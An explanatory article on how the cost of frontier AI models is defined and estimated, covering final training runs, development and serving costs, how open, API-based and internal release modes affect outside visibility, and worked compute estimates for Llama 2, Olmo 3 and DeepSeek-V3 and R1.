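# Measuring what frontier AI development costs, and how the way a model is released affects the measurement

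## What counts as the cost of a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A single model can write, translate, answer questions, produce software and do many other tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models in the United States, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai are among their Chinese competitors. Building one takes a great deal of computing, along with data and specialist staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

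Published figures range much more widely than that. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) gives a training cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion, about 1,300 times as much, on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The two companies work at different scales, but their figures also measure different things. DeepSeek's figure covers the chips for one training run, while Anthropic's covers a year of computing for every purpose, from research to answering customers' requests.

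### How a model is made and used

A frontier model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. It reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text, code or images. A short word is often one token, and a long word may be several.

Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for its intended use by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding or penalizing its outputs (reinforcement learning). Pre-training needs the most computing, while post-training has traditionally needed more human labour. Recent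 gains in ability, however, have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during inference, when a finished model generates replies to people's requests.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Analysts measure training computation in FLOP and hardware use in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip in use, or on reserve, for one hour, so ten chips running for an hour make ten chip-hours. Chips rarely work at their rated peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilization is the share of that peak that a workload achieves.

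Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, shows how these quantities fit together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists it in its public database with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. Meta ran about 1,000 Nvidia chips for 72 days, or 1.72 million chip-hours. Each chip had a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second, so at about 40% utilization the training run used nearly 8 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that the computing cost $1.1 million in 2023 dollars. Even in this simple case, the cost depends on what counts as the model. Pre-training the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million chip-hours, and the 70-billion-parameter version accounts for only about half of them.

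### From first experiments to daily use

Suppose a developer plans to build a model called Heron. The company starts spending money well before Heron exists. Researchers train many small models to compare designs, then repeat the promising experiments at a larger scale, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a big one. Some training runs crash or stall while someone looks for a bug, and occasionally the company trains a complete model and decides not to release it. The company pays for the chips in all of these cases.

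Other staff spend these months on data. They collect raw material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and organize people to label examples. They may also use existing models to write synthetic data, which takes more chip-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took between about 10% and 23% of the research computing budget at the three companies they examined. The rest went to this earlier work and other research.

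The final training run is the computation that produces Heron, normally including its post-training. Evaluation overlaps with the run because developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons. All these tests use chips and people's time but do not change any parameters, so their cost fits more naturally under development than under the run.

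Salaries and share awards accumulate throughout a model's development. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the development costs of a few well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total. Most of the rest was hardware, and energy was only 2% to 6%.

Once Heron is ready, the developer builds it into a product with a chat window, content filters and perhaps access to the web. Every request then uses chip time, whether it comes from a paying customer, a free user or one of the developer's own employees. If Heron is a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, each request uses more chip time. Staff also monitor the model for faults and update it. Further fine-tuning lets them add knowledge without repeating all of pre-training.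 This saves money but makes it harder to say when development ended.

### Three questions about cost

Heron's developer could give three honest answers to the question of what the model cost.

| Question | Term | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| What did the final run cost? | Cost of the final training run | Computing for the pre-training and post-training of the released model |
| What did it cost to arrive at the model? | Development cost | The final run, plus experiments, failed and abandoned runs, data, evaluation and staff |
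| What does it cost to run? | Serving cost (also inference or deployment cost) | Computing and operations needed to answer users' requests |

The final training run and the development around it are one-off expenses for each version of a model. Serving cost grows with every request, so it makes sense only as a rate, such as dollars per million tokens or per month. Depending on how much a model is used, serving it over its life may cost more than training it or far less.

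The right figure depends on the decision being made. The cost of the final run is most useful to regulators, since a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies) usually refers to that run alone. Forecasters use it too, because a series of final runs estimated in the same way shows how fast costs are growing. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues extended such a series to predict runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027.

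Forecasters also ask whether developers can raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest companies now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. These sums cover research and serving as well as final training runs, so they cannot be used directly to check the estimated cost of a single run.

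A would-be competitor cares about development cost, especially the share spent finding out what works. If that share is large, Denain and Wu argue, a company that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. But Epoch AI observes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a company with little computing power still finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users.

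Published cost figures can easily mislead governments that are considering building their own models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide written for governments, has a table of training hours and costs that lists DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million and MiniMax's M1 at $0.53 million. The two figures are not comparable, because the table marks the MiniMax figure as the cost of reinforcement learning only, which used 512 chips for three weeks. The table gives no cost for the earlier model that MiniMax started from, or for the 7.5 trillion tokens of further pre-training that came before the reinforcement learning.

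Investors look at serving cost first, because it shows whether each sale brings in more than it costs to deliver. They then need to know whether the surplus will pay for the next model. They can't tell either from a company's total computing bill unless it is split between serving and development. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

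### Buying, renting and dividing the bill

The measured cost of a frontier model depends on how the developer pays for its chips. A developer that owns them pays mostly in advance. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Accountants treat the $38 billion as capital expenditure, money spent on things that last, and the $0.9 billion as operating expense. To find the cost of one training run, an analyst has to amortize the hardware, charging the run for only the part of the purchase price that it used up.

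Suppose Heron's developer paid $400 million for chips that it expects to use for four years, and the final training run occupied all of them for three months. That is one-sixteenth of their working life, so the amortized cost is $25 million, excluding electricity. Both numbers are correct, because the developer had to raise $400 million before it could start, but the run used up only $25 million of the chips' value.

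Using cloud rental prices looks simpler, since a cloud company's flat price per chip-hour already covers electricity and networking. Cottier and colleagues priced frontier models both ways and found that cloud prices gave costs around twice as high on average as amortized hardware and energy. They regard the cloud figure as an overestimate for most frontier models because developers usually own their chips or have private rental agreements, as the full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), explains. The cloud price may be more realistic for a newcomer with neither.

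Large rental contracts can also commit a developer to spending almost as firmly as a purchase does. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. In another arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Under terms like these, an extra experiment on chips that would otherwise sit idle adds little to the bill, even though access to the chips may have cost billions.

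Timing is a further difficulty, because companies report spending by quarter or year and a model's development does not line up with those periods. If Heron's developer spends $300 million on research computing in one year, some of that goes to Heron, some to a smaller model released in the spring, and some to experiments for a successor released the following year. Some experiments may improve both Heron and the successor, and any way of splitting their cost is a convention. Denain and Wu dealt with the delay by comparing each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, reasoning that a company pays for a model's research several months before releasing it. That is a sensible approximation for a company's whole output, but it does not give the development cost of any one model.

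### Three ways to release a model

A model's release mode, the way its developer makes it available, affects who pays to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access. For questions of cost, these reduce to three modes.

In an open-weight release, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama models, the developer publishes the parameters so that other people can download the model and run it on their own computers. Most such releases leave out the training data and training code, which a "fully open" release includes. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy pays for the chips. This can be an obstacle, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer to hold. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, therefore distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it.

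In an API-based release, the model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Anyone can pay to send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out this way. The developer or its partner pays for the chips and recovers the expense by charging users, usually per token.

In a closed release, either only the developer and perhaps some selected organizations can use the model directly, or the public can use it only through the developer's own products. Google never opened Flamingo to outside users, and people could use version 7 of the image generator Midjourney only through Midjourney's own service.

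In everyday speech, people often use "closed" more loosely, for any model whose weights they cannot download. That includes both models on sale to any programmer and models that never leave the laboratory. The difference matters for measuring cost because a model on sale has a public price per token, while one kept in the laboratory has no price.

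## What each release mode lets outsiders see

Besides price, an outsider estimating what a model cost would want to know its size, the computation used to train it, the data, the discarded experiments, the number of staff and the developer's total spending. The table shows how much of this outsiders can find out under each release mode, with a separate column for fully open releases.

| Cost item | Fully open | Open-weight | API-based | Closed |
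|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Measurable | Measurable | Inferable | Invisible |
| Training computation | Measurable | Inferable | Inferable | Invisible |
| Data | Measurable | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Invisible |
| Experiments | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Invisible |
| Staff | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Invisible |
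| Serving cost | Measurable | Measurable | Inferable | Invisible |
| Total spending | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

"Measurable" means outsiders can count or measure the item using what the developer released. "Inferable" means they can estimate it indirectly, usually with a wide margin of error. "Developer's choice" means they know it only if the developer publishes it. "Invisible" means they have nothing to work from and developers rarely publish anything about it. The closed column describes a model that only the developer's own staff use. Models available to a few selected customers fall between that column and the API-based one. The bottom row is the same in every column because total spending is a figure for the whole company, not for any one model. A company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts, however it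 releases its models.

### Fully open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is one of the few developers of fully open models. Its Olmo 3 family has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released the weights, copies of the models saved partway through training, the training data, the code and the training logs (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., *Olmo 3*, 2025). Anyone can therefore count the tokens and check how many chips ran and for how long. The models are small by frontier standards, but outsiders can't see any frontier developer's costs in this much detail.

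Ettinger and colleagues report both the training time and the dollar cost of Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pre-training and related stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The 56 days include restarts after crashes but not the earlier research that produced the training recipe.

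Ai2 researchers later measured that research too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours used at every stage of the Olmo 3 project to estimate its environmental impact. The final runs for all the released versions took 1.49 million chip-hours. Hyperparameter searches (trials of different training settings), failed runs and other experiments took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the 8.34 million total. At the same $2 an hour, the total would cost about $16.7 million.

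Experiments took their smallest share, 68.5%, in pre-training because the final runs there were so large. Their share was more than 91% in every post-training stage. Morrison and colleagues found a development share of only about 50% for earlier models with simpler training, and they attribute the rise to the added stages, each of which needs its own trial and error. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated in 2024 that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, while the ratio for Olmo 3 was 5.6. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a similar study of the speech model Moshi, found that final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the computing, depending on the component and training stage.

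It is unclear how far these ratios apply to frontier companies. Final runs took 18% of the Olmo 3 total, within the 10% to 23% range that Denain and Wu estimated for three large developers. But Morrison and colleagues counted chip-hours for one family of models, while Denain and Wu divided up whole companies' research spending, which includes work unrelated to any particular release.

The two Ai2 papers also imply different chip-hour totals for nearly the same work. Fifty-six days on 1,024 chips makes 1.38 million chip-hours, but the stages that Morrison and colleagues list for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model add up to 1.22 million. Most of the gap is because pre-training used only half the cluster for its first nine and a half days, while the $2.75 million figure covers the whole cluster throughout. During reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model also spent about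 three-quarters of their time waiting for other chips to generate practice answers. An outsider who estimated the cost from the number of arithmetic operations would miss this idle time.

Even so, a fully open release does not include everything. Ai2's logs cover the runs behind the released models, and outsiders know the size of the experimental work only because Morrison and colleagues chose to publish it, about five months after the Olmo 3 report. The training data are public, but they don't show what they cost to produce. Ai2 spent a further 4.9 million chip-hours generating synthetic data on the Frontier supercomputer, which Morrison and colleagues left out of the 8.34 million because Frontier's AMD chips are slower. The Olmo 3 report names 67 authors, some of them at universities, which gives a rough headcount but doesn't show how long each person worked on the project or what they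 were paid.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can't see the logs and usually can't see the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and none came with the information about training data that the definition requires.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters exactly. With enough chips, they can also run the model, time it, and divide the cost of the chips for that time by the number of tokens produced. Independent hosting companies run these models commercially, and their prices are useful evidence of serving costs.

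Training computation depends mainly on the model's size and the number of tokens processed in training. Released weight files don't include the token count, so analysts have to rely on the developer for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, each for its flagship model. Five of the companies had released that model's weights, and four of those five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) had also disclosed how much data they used.

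Discarded experiments leave no trace in the weights. If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, had trained ten failed versions before the final run, the published file would look the same as if the first attempt had worked. Outsiders have to ask the developer, who sometimes answers. Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 staff, told reporters that it pre-trained its open-weight model Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, with a budget of roughly $20 million, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. If the whole budget had gone on that run of about 1.6 million chip-hours, each chip-hour would have cost more than $12, six times the price that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for the older H100. The budget probably also paid for other things, such as experiments, data or salaries, but outsiders cannot tell in what proportions.

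### Models behind an API

An API gives outsiders a price, a speed and a way to test quality. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and double that for a mode that runs up to two and a half times as fast. The page also gives many test scores, but not the model's size or training cost. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the earlier Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

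A price is weak evidence of what a model costs to run. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5.1 was. The newer model may need less computing per token, or Anthropic may have accepted a smaller profit, and outsiders can't tell which from the price alone.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the size of models that outsiders can reach only through an API. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the idea that a model has to store obscure facts in its parameters, because it cannot work out by reasoning, for example, the year a small museum opened. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Scores rose steadily with size, so Li could fit a line through the results and use it to estimate the size of models behind APIs from their answers.

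Li's estimates of model size are rough. When Li held out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Li's 90% range extends about threefold in each direction, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could have anywhere from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Models that refuse many questions look smaller than they are. Li says estimates from price and speed have a narrower range, but they can still be off by a factor of two or more because they depend on guesses about the chips and software behind the API.

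Other methods exploit details of the API. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes one that works even when the API returns a numerical score for only a single output token. It recovers the model's internal width, number of layers and parameter count, partly from response times. A developer could block it by withholding the scores and disguising the response times, so what outsiders can infer depends partly on how the developer designs its API. Because an exact size may be impossible to recover, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) also considers the easier question of which of two models is larger.

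Even an accurate parameter count is not enough to estimate training computation. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Training computation depends on the number in use, but Li's scores track the total more closely. Analysts also need the number of training tokens, which developers of API-only models rarely publish. An error in any of these quantities carries through to the final estimate.

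### Restricted and internal models

Anthropic's Mythos models fall between API-based and closed release, so outsiders can see their prices but cannot test them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Participants could buy access at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available to vetted cybersecurity and life-science users at $8 and $40, the same prices as Fable 5.2.

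One development cost may also cover models in two release modes. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Fable 5, which anyone can use, runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Adding a separate training cost for each would count most of the work twice.

Outsiders learn much less about models that stay inside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, longer tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. In September, OpenAI said an unreleased model more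 powerful than its GPT-6 Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Neither announcement gave outsiders a way to estimate the model's cost.

The number of unreleased models may grow. On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's summary, *'Stop training new models'*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, a database of released models will miss some of the most expensive training runs, and any trend drawn from it will be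 too low. The companies' total research spending will still include the money, but outsiders won't be able to match it to a model.

### Who pays to run the model

Release mode affects who pays to serve a model, and therefore whose accounts show the cost. Suppose people use a model called Heron to process a trillion tokens a month, at a serving cost of $1 per million tokens, or $1 million a month. If Heron is available only through its developer's API, the developer or its cloud partner pays all of that. If the developer publishes the weights and three-quarters of the use moves to other hosts and users' own machines, the developer pays $250,000 and the other hosts and users pay $750,000. The serving cost in the developer's accounts falls by three-quarters, even though Heron is no cheaper to run and may be more expensive if the smaller hosts cannot keep their chips busy.

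In the Mozilla report's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other problem. Open-weight models are now heavily used. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, a company that passes customers' requests to many different models. The open-weight share of the tokens Vercel handled rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures show which models people chose but not whose chips ran them, because many open-weight developers also sell access through their own APIs.

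The total cost of serving an open-weight model is harder to establish than the cost per token. Anyone can measure the cost per token on their own chips, but people who run private copies have no reason to report how much they use them. The developer of an API-based model knows its total serving cost, and any accounts the company publishes may include the combined total for all its models.

With restricted and internal models, the developer bears more of the cost. The $100 million in free usage that Anthropic promised for Mythos Preview is presumably valued at list prices, so the computing behind it could cost much less. When employees use an internal model, no customer pays for it. If they use it to write code or generate training data, as Anthropic's staff did with Model 2, the cost of running it becomes part of the cost of developing the next model.

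### Openness and transparency

A developer that gives away a model may not disclose what the model cost to develop. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes the openness of a model from the transparency of a company, which depends on whether the company discloses significant information about its practices.

Wan and colleagues' scores provide a test of the assumption, at least for the flagship models of mid-2025. On questions about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, all five companies that released their weights scored at least 75%, while six of the eight that kept them private scored zero. On the nine questions about computing, which cover training computation, hardware and energy use, the open-weight companies averaged 40% and the others 17%. IBM, which released its weights, and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses and kept its weights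 private, both scored 100% on these questions. Without them, the averages fall to 25% and 5%.

More open developers tend to disclose more about their computing, but not always. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that three of the best-known open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, ranked in the bottom half overall. The type of customer also seems to matter, since the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they built their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may regard their computing as a competitive advantage. They also note that disclosure was poorest for the models that probably used the most computation.

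Only IBM and Writer disclosed to the index what their models cost to build. IBM put its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. The two breakdowns are hard to compare because they use different categories, but no frontier developer gave as much detail.

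A company can also change what it discloses from one year to the next. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the training computation of its flagship model, about 6 × 10²³ operations. In 2025 it released the weights of its flagship but did not disclose the training computation.

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights but few cost details. Anyone can download the model and measure its size and serving cost. However, Meta published no technical report for it, disclosed no development cost and met only two of the nine criteria on computing. Because Meta is a listed company, its total spending is public, but its accounts combine AI with the rest of its business, so outsiders cannot work out Llama 4's cost from them.

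Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, and it scored zero on computing in the 2025 index. In 2026 it had to publish audited accounts to sell shares to the public, and in them it reported spending $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Investors now know more about Anthropic's total spending than about that of many open-weight developers, but they still do not know how large any Claude model is. MiniMax and Z.ai have both released open-weight models and published stock-market accounts, so outsiders can examine their models and compare them with what the companies spent.

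## Estimating the computation in the final training run

The final training run is the part of a model's cost that outsiders can estimate most directly, because they can work it out either from the chips used and how long they ran or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method to check whether a model passes a computation threshold in the EU's AI Act. An analyst with enough information for both methods can compare the results.

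### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula is:

Computation = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, since manufacturers give peak speed in operations per second. Developers who describe a training run often give the type of chip and the chip-hours but rarely the utilization, so analysts use a figure from similar runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. In their study of MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training. They also assumed that the companies used Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but move data more slowly. Even when the number of chip-hours is exact, the estimated number of operations is therefore accurate only to within about a factor of two.

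### Counting from the model

The other formula needs no information about chips:

Computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic that training does with each parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software compares the prediction with the real text and calculates how to adjust the model. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because at every layer the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. That adds four operations to the forward pass's two, for a total of six.

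Llama 2-70B is a simple case because it uses all its parameters for every token. Six times 70 billion parameters times 2 trillion tokens is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within about 10% of the estimate from its chip-hours at 40% utilization.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. The omitted arithmetic grows with the length of the text. "Training tokens" means tokens processed, so data used twice counts twice.

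In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Each has one expert that handles every token and 256 others, of which any one token uses 8. Using the configuration file that DeepSeek released with the weights, Epoch AI calculated that the sets of 256 experts hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A token uses one thirty-second of those, or about 20 billion. Adding the 18 billion or so parameters outside these experts gives 38 billion, close to DeepSeek's own figure of 37 billion active parameters.

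### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek published enough data to apply both formulas. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training ran on 2,048 H800 chips and took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 180,000 chip-hours. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 55 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million.

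Multiplying 6 FLOP per parameter per token by DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This covers only pre-training, but the later stages took just 4% of the chip-hours.

At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.66 million hours, so their utilization was about 35%. That percentage depends on which peak speed the analyst chooses, because chips work faster on less precise numbers stored in fewer bits, and DeepSeek did part of its training in 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu list the H800's peak speed in each format, and these speeds give the first two rows of the table.

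| Peak speed used | Operations per second per chip | Utilization of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 35% |
| 8-bit, plug-in card version of the chip | 1.513 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| 8-bit, at twice the 16-bit speed | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |

The third row is there because the two published speeds seem to belong to different versions of the H800. On the same version, halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed. Epoch AI also arrived at 23%, assuming DeepSeek had the plug-in cards. None of the rows is exactly right for a run that mixed formats. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that developers who train this way convert only part of the calculation to 8 bits, so their speed less than doubles.

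Every row has the same number of operations. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the format, and Epoch AI's database also counts them this way.

These percentages come from dividing one estimate by the other, so they can show whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent but do not independently confirm either estimate. A utilization above 100% would be impossible, and one of 2% would suggest that the company had used far more chip time than its model needed. A utilization of 17% to 35% is believable.

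Epoch AI argued that DeepSeek's reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, although many people thought they were too low when the report came out. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3 405B supports DeepSeek's figures. Interconnects puts that model's training at 30.8 million chip-hours, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Llama 3 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. The difference in active parameters therefore explains nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

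Epoch AI also worked out why utilization was not higher. At each of the 58 layers, a token's data (7,168 numbers of 16 bits each) has to reach 8 experts, most of them on other chips. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes. Sending it all over the network between DeepSeek's servers would have taken about 11 days, and training needs several such transfers. Communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days the whole run lasted. DeepSeek avoided this partly by sending data while the chips were calculating, and partly by arranging for each token's experts to be close together in the cluster.

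### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

In pre-training, the developer knows in advance how much text the model will process, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, producing several answers to each question. A program or another model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. To count the operations, an analyst needs the number of questions, the number of answers per question and the average answer length, but developers seldom publish all three.

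Utilization is also much lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. In pre-training, a chip can process thousands of tokens of existing text at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Some chips may also sit idle while others generate answers, as with Olmo 3. Denain and Wu's article gives a utilization range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in its main text but 1% to 10% in its appendix, so the estimates are very uncertain.

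DeepSeek-R1 gives a rare chance to check such estimates. DeepSeek built this reasoning model on the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and released it in January 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company first revealed the model's training cost that September, in material accompanying Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

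The preprint version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the figure down. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. This took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Creating examples for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. Training R1 itself took the same 512 chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. The total of 147,000 chip-hours is about 5% of what DeepSeek had used for DeepSeek-V3.

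The preprint also allows a rough estimate of R1-Zero's utilization. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI had estimated from a chart in the original paper that the average answer was about 4,000 tokens long, which would make 21 billion tokens. It also estimated that each token took about 8 operations per active parameter, with 4 for generating the token, because DeepSeek-V3's attention needs unusually many operations, and 4 for the backward pass. That makes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than 2% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. The answers became much longer towards the end of training, so the real figure may be several per cent, still far below the 35% of pre-training.

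Soon after R1 came out, Epoch AI tried to estimate the computation used in its reinforcement learning without knowing the chip-hours or the number of answers per step. It assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, and got 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That was about a hundred times too high, if its estimate of the average answer length was right. Epoch AI had said that the assumed number of questions and answers was its biggest source of uncertainty, but its example was an error of a factor of two.

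Yet Epoch AI's estimate of the chip-hours for R1-Zero was only about five times too high, at about 490,000 compared with the published 101,000. Epoch AI had overestimated the number of operations, but it had also overestimated how busy the chips would be by assuming the same level as in pre-training, and the two errors partly cancelled out. For reinforcement learning, reported chip-hours are a much better basis for a cost estimate than a count of operations.

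It is also debatable which of these chip-hours belong to R1's final run. DeepSeek used some of R1-Zero's answers as training examples for R1, but it trained R1 from the base model, not from R1-Zero. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers of the most capable models should count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but need not count the training of a "parent" model used for distillation. On that reading, R1's total would include the 5,000 chip-hours for creating examples, while the 101,000 for R1-Zero could arguably be left out. The guidelines also exclude evaluations, reward models (which score answers) and experiments that only taught the researchers something.

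These questions matter more as post-training grows. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers have since increased post-training much faster than pre-training, so the formula based on training tokens leaves out a growing part of the run.

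### Models with undisclosed training

For most API-based models, outsiders lack the inputs for either formula, so Epoch AI infers the amount of computation from other evidence, mainly test scores, what is known about the developer's computers, and company statements or press reports.

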